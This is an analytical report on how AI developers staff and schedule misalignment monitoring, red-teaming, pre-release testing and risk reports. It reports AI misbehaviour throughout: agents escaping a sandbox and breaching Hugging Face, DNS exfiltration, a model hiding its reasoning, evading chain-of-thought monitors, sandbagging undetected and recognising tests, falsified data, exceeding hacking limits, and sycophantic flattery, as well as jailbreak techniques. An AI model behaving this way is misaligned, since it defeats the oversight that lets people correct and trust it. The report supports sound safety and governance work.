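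OpenAI's August 2026 system uses far more compute, equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors (inference means running a trained model). It too starts with probes, which check every token. Automated investigators then examine an agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. In August OpenAI extended this monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

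The 20% and 1% figures are for different monitoring tasks, so they don't show that OpenAI's engineers are 20 times less efficient. Anthropic's classifiers look for a narrow range of dangerous content in a conversation. OpenAI's investigators have to work out whether an agent that has run for hours exceeded its instructions, which is difficult because the same command may be legitimate in one task and an attack in another.

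Some of OpenAI's monitoring also skips the cheaper first stage. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's expanded system. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, the probes are so sensitive that reinforcement learning runs on the most advanced models, and employees' use of the Codex coding agent, go straight to the second stage. For that traffic, *f* in the formula is 100%, so OpenAI pays the second-stage cost on all of it.

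The second stage is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Anything it flags goes to an investigating agent that can read the full history and run code to check the evidence. For sensitive work, a further automated stage compares the agent's record with network logs before anyone decides to call a person. Each stage takes more resources than the last and should handle far fewer cases, but OpenAI has not published what share of cases passes from each stage to the next.

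The total cost is also unknown. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass it on to customers, but the company did not disclose how much of its compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At a 20% overhead, monitoring 5% of its inference compute would add 1% to the total, and monitoring half would add 10%. The monitored share has probably grown since August. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described monitoring of frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

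### Costs that end and costs that grow

A company that budgets for monitoring as part of a launch will pay for only some of it.

| When the company pays | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| Mostly once | Writing the rules, collecting examples, building the alert system |
| At each release | Retraining probes, setting thresholds, red-teaming the result |
| All year, whatever the traffic | People on call, tests of the monitors themselves |
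| In proportion to use | Running the detectors, examining flags, human review |

Engineers can trade some up-front costs for costs that grow with use. Traditional classifiers learn from thousands of examples that people have selected and labelled, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead read a written policy each time they judge a piece of content. Staff can change the policy without collecting new examples or retraining the model, which helps when a threat is still evolving. In exchange, the company pays for a model to reason through each judgement.

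A company can also pass monitoring work to its customers. OpenAI offers a version of its agent monitoring to businesses that build on its models. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's technical guide to the service, explains that it reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation, but that a flag does not establish that anyone did anything wrong. Someone still has to investigate the flag. Unlike the internal system, this version does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers, NDTV Profit reports, although large customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI can therefore add customers without adding reviewers at the same rate. How quickly someone reviews an alert depends on each customer's staffing, and a small firm may have nobody to do it.

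### Why a launch team would respond too late

Harm accumulates as long as a faulty model stays in use. Suppose a flaw affects one conversation in 10,000. At 50 million conversations a day, it affects about 100 conversations in half an hour and 15,000 in three days. If a company needed two weeks to reassemble its launch team, the total would reach 70,000.

An AI agent can do harm in a single session. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during evaluations on which OpenAI was not running its misalignment monitors. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through its improved monitoring system, which produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident its engineers had already studied,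 so the result probably overstates how well the system would handle a new kind of attack.

Better evidence comes from an incident in September, when a model in training used DNS, the system that looks up web addresses, to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Diario TI.

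Responding to alerts like that requires a minimum number of staff, however much traffic the model gets. There are 168 hours in a week, so keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes more than four full-time staff, before allowing for holidays. Doing this for each of the three teams that OpenAI pages would take at least 13 people. It is cheaper to have people on call at home overnight, as most on-call software engineers are, but they won't do it for long if false alarms keep waking them.

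False alarms already limit OpenAI's coverage at night. Only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour, Diario TI reports. Alerts about other traffic page staff only during working hours, and the company has turned off paging for internal Codex use. A 40-hour working week covers 24% of the week, and an alert just after 5 p.m. on a Friday could wait 64 hours. Making the monitors more accurate would help more here than hiring more responders, and that work continues all year.

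Automation can shorten the wait. Some critical alerts already pause the activity without a human decision, according to NDTV Profit, and OpenAI is building a safeguard that would do the same if nobody rules out a critical alert within 30 minutes. Staff could then sleep through more of the night, but in the morning they would still have to decide whether the alert was real and whether it was safe to restart the activity.

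#### The GPT-4o update

Pre-launch tests can also miss failures that involve no attacker or rogue agent. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

In the accounts it published over the following week, OpenAI said that its standard evaluations had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the evaluation and user-trial results were good.

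By Sunday, staff could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they had to avoid new problems. Detection took about two days, and full containment took about two more.

OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A critical essay, *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, blames that signal and argues that the model kept doing harm after the rollback. If so, the problem was less fully contained than the four-day timeline suggests.

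Staged monitoring of the kind described above would probably not have caught this. A detector scores one conversation at a time, and a single flattering reply looks harmless. The problem was how often the model flattered people. A company can measure that with a random sample, which doesn't have to grow with traffic. If the share of sycophantic replies rises from 5% to 6%, comparing 10,000 conversations from before an update with 10,000 from after it will normally reveal the change. That is 0.02% of a day's traffic in the illustration. This monitoring takes little compute, but staff must have decided beforehand to measure sycophancy and must be at work to see the result.

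#### Legal deadlines

To meet legal deadlines for reporting incidents, a company must be able to respond at any time of year. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a general limit of 72 hours. The European Commission's code allows between two and 15 days for an initial report, depending on the harm.

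A company that launches four models a year and assembles a safety team for four weeks around each launch has a team for 16 weeks out of 52. An incident at a random time therefore has a 69% chance of happening when there is no team. The company might be able to reassemble one within fifteen days, but not within 24 hours, and in those 24 hours someone must recognise the incident, judge how dangerous it is and find the right authority.

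These laws are a weaker reason to pay for detection. The deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors less will have fewer deadlines to meet. The Californian law also defines critical incidents narrowly, as events such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The GPT-4o update would probably not have qualified. A company that built just enough capacity to comply could promptly report the incidents it knew about and still miss most of what went wrong.

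### Monitors that go stale

A good argument against relying on a permanent monitoring team is that a monitor that works on one model may work badly on the next. A company that keeps its monitors running without retuning them at each release may be paying for monitors that no longer protect it.

The technical case for permanent monitoring capacity is strong because monitors may need to be rebuilt or adjusted when a model changes. An activation probe reads the internal signals of one particular model. Cunningham and colleagues built theirs on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to guard that same model, and a successor with different internals would need a new probe. Monitors that read text have a similar problem. OpenAI found that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more than those built on two sister models, but it acknowledged that part of the advantage came from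 optimising the instructions for Sol, according to Diario TI. If OpenAI switched to a newer model without rewriting those instructions, it could lose some of that advantage.

Safeguards can also weaken between versions of the same product. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company found that those models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and responded by adjusting the conditions under which they refuse high-risk requests. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it acts.

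Chain-of-thought monitoring may be losing its value more generally. Bensinger's *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (2026) reported that the first Astra was more likely than earlier models to conceal or disguise its reasoning, though it could not yet do so consistently on complicated problems. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that the model also writes out its reasoning less often, which OpenAI said was unintentional. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute also cautions that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

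Tests that a company runs only at launch become outdated. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that as models improve, they get better at noticing fake data and obstacles that seem designed to test them, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. OpenAI therefore supplements fixed tests with observations from real use. Engineers can use those observations to find where the tests and monitors are outdated, but only if someone collects them between releases.

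Retuning the monitors also appears to take much less work than running them. Anthropic's final classifier system went through about 1,736 hours of red-teaming, or roughly 290 days at six productive hours a day. Repeating that for four releases a year would take about 1,160 days, compared with more than 10,000 days a year for human review in the earlier illustration. The comparison leaves out the work of the engineers who build the new probes, but it suggests that a company with the resources to monitor a popular model can also retune its monitors at every release.

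Retuning classifiers only at each release would not be enough, because attackers can find new jailbreaks at any time. Nobody in Anthropic's bug bounty found a jailbreak that fully defeated the two-classifier version of its system. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the program later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. When that happens between releases, someone has to update the classifier without waiting for the next model.

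Retuning the model itself is riskier. If developers penalise a model in training whenever its written reasoning reveals misconduct, the model may learn to hide the reasoning and continue to misbehave. OpenAI has seen this happen, so when a training sample sets off a misalignment monitor, it leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the sample in the training data. OpenAI also checks how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour in each new model, during training and before deployment. That check is part of each release, and it needs people who know how the monitors performed on the previous model.

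## What happens to testing when it is tied to a release date?

Unlike monitoring, testing a new model has to finish by the release date. Testers therefore have a definite job, and managers know when the testers will be free again. But when a company brings a launch forward, the testers have less time.

### Why companies assign testers to a release

A new model may need testers that the previous one did not. ITPro reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on one set of hacking challenges and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% a few months later. A company with enough security experts to test the first model might well have had too few to test the second.

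Other tests are pointless on some models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team chooses what to attack. Large models can often follow malicious instructions disguised in base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. A smaller model may not understand base64, so trying these attacks on it would probably waste the team's time.

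Testers also need to work on the product that people will use. When Microsoft's team tested a model that accepts both text and images, it usually refused written requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the instructions were in an image. The team also found a flaw that testing an AI model alone would have missed. A video-processing application contained an outdated piece of ordinary software that could have let an attacker reach internal systems by uploading a malicious file.

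Companies also release new products built on a model after the model itself has launched. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, and 26 days later the company added an appendix on Dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. If a company assigned testers only to model launches, nobody would have the job of testing a product like Dots.

The last argument for assignment is that a named group feels responsible for getting an answer. The emergency physicians who moved their own patients along faster are some evidence for this, although from a hospital rather than AI testing. In AI testing, the people responsible for finding a problem may not be the ones responsible for fixing it. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to fix them. If the testers leave after reporting their findings, somebody else has to check the repairs. Microsoft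 avoided this with its Phi-3 models by alternating several rounds of attack and repair, which kept testers involved longer than a single round would have.

### Standing pools that companies call on by project

Microsoft set up a permanent red team in 2018 and assigns it to one product after another. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products, or about one operation every two and a half weeks. In each operation, the testers started with the harm the product could do and worked backwards to the ways an attacker might cause it. Other teams at the company ran the standard safety benchmarks, so the red team could look for problems that nobody had yet written a test for.

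OpenAI (2023) invited outside specialists in fields from chemistry to child safety to join its Red Teaming Network, which it offered as an alternative to recruiting again before each major launch. OpenAI would choose members for each project by their expertise and pay them for their time. Some might work as little as five to ten hours a year.

A standing list of red-teamers saves a company weeks of finding and vetting people, but it doesn't guarantee that they will be free. It also supplies less labour than its length suggests. If 100 members each gave ten hours a year, OpenAI would have 1,000 hours. Red-teamers spent about that long on a single biological-risk campaign for the o3 and o4-mini models, according to OpenAI's April 2025 system card.

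Applications to the network closed in December 2023, and Microsoft's figures stop in 2024. By 2026 OpenAI was using a narrower version of the same idea for biological risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) invited a vetted list of trusted red-teamers, along with new applicants, to attack one model in one product, the desktop version of Codex. The first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five test questions would win $25,000. Because OpenAI pays mainly for success, it can have many people try without paying for all their hours. But the program tests only one product, and if nobody succeeds, OpenAI learns little unless it knows how hard people tried.

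OpenAI has also advertised a permanent job directing this kind of temporary work. The *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* will be an expert in biological and chemical risks who helps shape test plans, guides internal and outside testers, and develops the bounty programs. For cybersecurity, the company said it would hire specialist red-teaming organisations. In both cases, someone at the company has to know what to ask outsiders to test and how to interpret their findings, and that person is hard to recruit in the last two weeks before a launch.

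### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it gave to safety testing (summarized in Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate models. They used to have months, according to Chivers (2025) in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing and that one current tester called the new approach "reckless".

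Eight sources are good evidence that people inside the process felt rushed. The comparison of six months with a few days is weaker, because six months was the whole testing period for GPT-4, while a few days was how long particular people had with a newer model. Some of them may have been rerunning tests that had taken months to develop.

METR's work on o3 spanned 15 days, according to OpenAI, and METR used earlier versions of the model. METR said that it had evaluated the model "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task). It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, as quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR did not mean that it had less time than it had for o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model, according to a correction in All Global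 News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, though many readers took its statement as a complaint that its time had been cut.

For the same release, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, aimed to run each of its sabotage tests up to five times and report the best score. It said operational constraints limited it to one attempt at some tests and left it with no o3 results for others. Apollo therefore described its assessment as a conservative lower bound on what the models could do.

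The complaints were similar more than a year later. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days instead of weeks. Several outside groups often had to share one connection to the model, with a usage cap, so they ran out of capacity as well as time. Larger tests were also using more and more compute.

| Model | Who was testing | Reported time | Source |
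|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Everyone involved | Six months | Financial Times, through City AM |
| o3, April 2025 | Some testers | Days | Financial Times, through The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | OpenAI |
| Unnamed models, July 2026 | Some testers | Days instead of weeks | Axios |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days | OpenAI |

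Outside testers are poorly placed to ask for more time or access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. He thought this was why testing windows were short and access was limited. It may also lead testers to complain in public less than they would like to, in which case the published evidence understates the problem.

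### Can automation make a short test good enough?

OpenAI replied to the Financial Times that automated testing had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reported. If automation can do the same testing in much less time, the number of days spent is a poor measure of how much testing a model got.

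When new products began arriving faster than Microsoft's red team could test them by hand, the team built PyRIT, a free tool that disguises prompts, runs known attacks and scores the answers. Automated tests can also be repeated many times, which matters because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

The Astra system card describes a later, more developed version of this practice. OpenAI keeps jailbreaks from earlier testing and tries them on each new model. It also uses automated attackers, including GPT-Red, that invent new attacks and adapt to the model's answers. Some of these attackers are not used in training, so OpenAI can check whether the model also resists attackers it wasn't trained against. Safeguards also carry over between releases, and OpenAI reports that it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February 2026, partly by using automated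 red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks.

Simulating a deployment before it happens saves the most staff time. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue each one from the same point. Another model imitated the tools, and an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. At ten minutes per run, a person would need about 18,000 hours to read every run, but only about 18 hours to read the 107 flagged as serious.

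Automation also explains how Apollo could learn anything about Astra in three days. It had high-throughput access to the model for two of those days and completed 10,000 runs of one test. Astra falsified data in 17 of them, or 0.17%, whereas Sol had falsified data in 36 of 100 runs on the same test. A tester would need seven runs with Sol, but about 1,760 with Astra, to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. As models behave better, testers need more runs to find the remaining problems, which is one reason a shared connection with a usage cap hinders them so much. A faster connection would help them more than extra days.

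#### Tests that wear out

The savings last only while the tests remain useful. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests, which hide malicious instructions in material the model reads, because recent models nearly always pass them. It had already introduced harder tests of ordinary harmful requests for the same reason. Astra has now reached 99.99% on another test, which measures whether users can override higher-priority instructions.

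A rough formula shows how this affects the cost of a release. If a test takes *B* person-weeks to build, works for *n* releases, and takes *r* person-weeks to run and interpret each time, then

cost per release = *B*/*n* + *r*.

Suppose *B* is 12, *r* is 1, and doing the same work by hand would take 5 person-weeks per release. The automated test takes 3 person-weeks per release if it lasts for six releases, but 7 if it lasts for two. It has to last for more than three releases to be worth building. This is easier when releases are frequent, since each model is likely to be only a little more capable than the one before.

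Replacement tests can be very expensive. A customer asked EquiStamp, which evaluates models, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a test. One AI company suggested having its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would be much cheaper but would involve attacking other people's software.

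Testers also have to build new tests when they learn of new kinds of failure. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wrote one that gives a model an extremely hard hacking task and a tempting but forbidden shortcut. Sol attacked the shortcut 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. Britain's AI Security Institute based another test on real cases in which models had attacked open-source software projects. The test gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra went beyond the intended limits in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

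Those 60 runs are a serious reason not to rely on a fixed set of automated tests. Both tests check whether a model breaks the rules when a hacking task is too hard, yet Astra passed OpenAI's test every time and failed the institute's 12% of the time. Running OpenAI's test more times would not have revealed the failures that the institute found. To find them, someone had to read about recent incidents and think of a new situation to put the model in.

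#### Where human judgement is still the limit

People still have to decide what the results of automated tests mean, and this has become harder. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Given this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned. Thousands of extra runs can give a precise rate of misbehaviour in a test without showing how the model would behave elsewhere.

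The AI Security Institute faced the same question. Astra frequently considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes it was right. The results would be much less worrying if it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that it was in a simulation. When the release date arrived and OpenAI published the system card, the institute was still running experiments to find out whether this was so.

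Automated auditing, in which one model reviews another's behaviour, depends heavily on being able to read the reviewed model's reasoning. AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose and caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR also had OpenAI answer an assurance checklist about the model, because only the company could see some of the things that could make the results misleading.

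The method may be less reliable for newer models, since Astra is more likely than its predecessors to conceal its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra, when told to, can deliberately do badly on a test without setting off monitors designed to detect such behavior. Astra's concealment also casts some doubt on the deployment simulation, because the monitor judged misconduct from the model's reasoning. Astra probably does behave better than Sol, since many other tests showed the same result, but some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could be because its misconduct is less visible in its reasoning.

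A lack of specialist knowledge may now limit AI judges less than it did. In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found AI judges unreliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science, and relied on human experts there. Models' knowledge of those subjects has since grown considerably. People will probably be needed for longer in the other jobs the team reserved for them, such as judging how a reply might affect someone who is grieving or thinking about suicide, or what counts as harmful in another culture. These testers spend their days with disturbing material and sometimes need to stop, so it is unwise to plan a launch that depends on them working longer hours.

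Even routine results take time to check. On September 22, 19 days after it published the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health tests that it had misconfigured. The same day, it added results from updated versions of some alignment tests. A company can make such corrections after a launch, but by then it has already used the original figures to decide whether to launch.

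OpenAI's reply is right about known risks, because a company with a good library of automated tests can check in days whether a new model has become worse at resisting old attacks. The reply is much less convincing about new risks, for which people have to invent the tests and interpret the results. The company can do much of the inventing between launches if it keeps people employed to do it, but they can't interpret results until they have the new model to test.

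### What the European code requires

The European Commission's code includes unusually specific commitments about what testers should have for the full evaluations that companies carry out before putting one of the most advanced models on the market.

| Resource | What signatories agree to provide |
|---|---|
| Time | Enough to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. "At least 20 business days" is an example that suits most risks and methods |
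| Compute | An adequate budget, including for sufficiently long runs, tests in parallel and repeats |
| Staff | Adequate staffing |
| Engineering | An adequate budget and support, including to find bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is |
| Access | Adequate access, including, as appropriate, to the model's internal signals, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards |
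| Information | As appropriate, the model's specifications, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results |

Outside evaluators should also get adequate resources, although a company may rely on their assurance that they have enough staff. The code gives 20 business days only as an example, so a shorter test doesn't automatically violate it.

Twenty business days usually take 28 calendar days. METR had 15 days with o3, a little over half of that, and Apollo had three days with Astra, about a tenth. These comparisons aren't quite fair, because the 20 days include designing and debugging the tests, and an established evaluator can do most of that before it sees the model. A group that has to write new tests for an unfamiliar capability can't, so the code makes the appropriate time depend on how novel the method is.

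The European Commission's code also asks for tests that draw out everything a model can do. Testers have to be as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and they should give it tools that match those it will have in use. METR's simple scaffolds for o3 would probably not have met that standard on their own. OpenAI also tested the model, using several methods to draw out its abilities, including custom training and different scaffolds, but it too described its results as a lower bound.

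Smaller updates can avoid much of this work. A company needs no outside evaluators for a risk if the new model scores no higher than an already assessed one on lightweight benchmarks, raises no materially different scenarios, and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. Automated tests therefore help decide whether a release needs a full team. This is a sensible use of them, but it gives a company a reason to keep using old benchmarks, because a new model can't score much higher on a test that the assessed model already passes almost perfectly.

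The code also provides for outside testing after launch. Unless a model qualifies as similarly safe, companies agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Because these evaluators have no release date to meet, they could finish work like the AI Security Institute's follow-up experiments, although the public would already be using the model by then.

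### Testing during training

Some evaluators want to do much of the testing earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable but badly aligned model will do harm during training or the company's own tests. The Hugging Face breach supports his argument, since it happened during an evaluation and no pre-release deadline could have prevented it. METR made a related point about o3, that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety by testing a fully trained model.

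In practice a company would test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The European Commission's code already includes a light version of this. Companies choose trigger points, such as a certain amount of training compute, a stage of development or a new group of users, and run quick tests at each one. The tests can be automated and don't have to meet the standards in the table. If the results are worrying, the company looks more closely or starts a full assessment.

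OpenAI has run automated tests throughout training since at least o3, with a final round on the versions it planned to launch. For Astra, it added alignment tests that the model had to pass before staff could use it, followed by a period of restricted use. The company therefore has to decide whether to allow internal use well before the public launch, and testers can block that use.

Early testing also makes staffing easier. In the earlier example, a launch needs 30 person-weeks of work in two weeks, and therefore 15 testers. If testers can do 18 person-weeks of that work during 12 weeks of training, the company needs the equivalent of one and a half people during training and six in the final two weeks. Managers can also learn from early results that they will need more of a particular kind of expert, such as virologists, while there is still time to find them.

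Test results from a checkpoint may not apply to the finished model. A former technical employee of OpenAI told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints instead of the final version was bad practice, and the company replied that the two were nearly identical. The American and British governments' AI testing institutes were more cautious, warning after they evaluated an early version of o1 that an updated version might give different findings (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

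Astra's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, a change OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. Somebody who tested an early checkpoint could have concluded that monitors could rely on the model's reasoning, but that conclusion would have been out of date by the launch. If testers had to repeat half of the early work in the staffing example on the final model, the company would need between ten and eleven people at the end instead of six. That is still fewer than 15, but the reduction is much smaller.

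Early tests can also lose their value if developers train the model until it passes them. OpenAI used separate attackers and built some tests only after Astra's training had finished, which is a good defence against this. But it means some of the testing has to stay at the end, however much of the rest a company does earlier.

Testing earlier also increases the security risk of giving evaluators a model with few safeguards, a risk the code tells companies to account for. Chan thinks that earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring would all help, but that it is hard for people to securely contain something much smarter than they are. A company that tests a model during training therefore needs monitoring, and staff to respond to alerts, from the first checkpoint it tests.

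## Should risk assessments follow releases or the calendar?

To assess a model's risk, a company has to weigh test results together with the model's safeguards, how people use it and the harm that could follow, because test results alone don't show how dangerous it is. The company can do this at every release, at regular intervals, or whenever its models become significantly more capable. Anthropic has tried versions of all three since 2023 and published its reasons for switching, so its experience is the best available evidence on the drawbacks of each approach.

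### Why Anthropic gave up its three-month deadline

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set the three-month evaluation interval that the company later missed by three days. Its teams spent the extra time finding better ways to draw out what the models could do, and Anthropic thought this improved the evaluations. Some evaluations still lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without them, a model can look less capable than it is, although Anthropic thought it had probably not underestimated its models by much.

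A three-day delay is too short to prove anything about a three-month schedule. The list of past changes at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a better argument against that schedule. The company found that the schedule had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and better methods.

In October 2024 Anthropic began requiring a comprehensive assessment after six months' worth of improvements to a trained model, or after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so tripling both raises it ninefold.

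If effective compute rises ninefold every year, an example Anthropic uses elsewhere in its policy, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. If the pace of progress doubled, effective compute would rise 81-fold in a year, and a fourfold increase would take less than four months. Unlike a calendar rule, a capability trigger therefore produces more assessments when progress speeds up.

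For a short time Anthropic also wrote separate risk reports for its strongest models. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, because tests were becoming less able to rule out a dangerous level of capability. It published the Opus 4.6 report on February 10, 2026. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy introduced Risk Reports, which cover all of Anthropic's public models together and don't have to coincide with a release.

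Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wanted to separate describing a risk from deciding what to do about it. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause development. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls enormous pressure to conclude that models fell below those thresholds, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. A Risk Report doesn't block a launch, whatever its conclusion, so its writers have less reason to play down a risk.

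That is an argument about consequences more than about timing. A company could publish reports on a fixed schedule and still promise to stop if one showed too much risk, or it could assess every release and ignore the results. A fixed schedule does remove one source of pressure, because nobody is waiting for the report before launching a product.

### What Anthropic's current rules require

Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover every model that is publicly available on its coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. It must also cover internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. At a minimum, these include any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

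A Risk Report covers developments up to its coverage date. Anthropic introduced this date because it wanted Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards, and staff were having to add very recent developments at short notice. The company published its first report on February 24 and its second on August 14, ten days before the six-month limit set by its rules. The second report's coverage date was July 15, 30 days before publication.

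To avoid repetition, Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the main analysis of misalignment is nearly 60 pages long and focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. The section on all the other models is about one page long.

System cards still accompany releases, and they can build on the latest Risk Report. The card for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, has sections on how the new model changes that report's analysis of biological risks and of AI research. Staff only have to work out which parts of the argument no longer hold for each new model, rather than repeat all of it.

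Anthropic must publish an analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those models. Its risk report covering only Claude Mythos Preview, published between the February and August reports, appears to be such an analysis.

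### Other companies' rules and the law

OpenAI and Google DeepMind rely less on fixed dates. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, agents used only by staff if they substantially advance what AI can do, and changes that make an earlier report out of date. These triggers may soon change. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

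Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework originally set a timetable much like Anthropic's. In May 2024, the company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The September 2025 version instead calls for regular evaluations, at no fixed interval, to check whether models are approaching critical capability levels.

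The European Commission's code and California's SB 53 tie risk assessments to both releases and the calendar. Companies that sign the code give the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model when they put it on the market, and update the report if something undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. They also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or they will release a more capable one within a month.

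SB 53 requires developers to publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and a system card can serve as this report. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

| Rule | Trigger | Scope | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards | A release | The new model | With the release |
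| Anthropic's Risk Reports | The calendar | All public models and the riskiest internal ones | Every 3–6 months |
| Anthropic's off-cycle analyses | A significant increase in capability or risk | One public or internal model | At release, or within 30 days of the determination for an internal model |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A planned release, a major internal agent or a significant change in deployment | The model or system concerned | Before deployment |
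| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A model approaching or reaching a critical capability level | The most capable models, including some large internal deployments | Regular tests, and a safety review before release if a model reaches a level |
| European Commission's code | Market entry, a material change or the calendar | Each covered model | At market entry, then at least every six months for the most capable |
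| SB 53's release reports | A new or substantially modified model | That model | At or before deployment |
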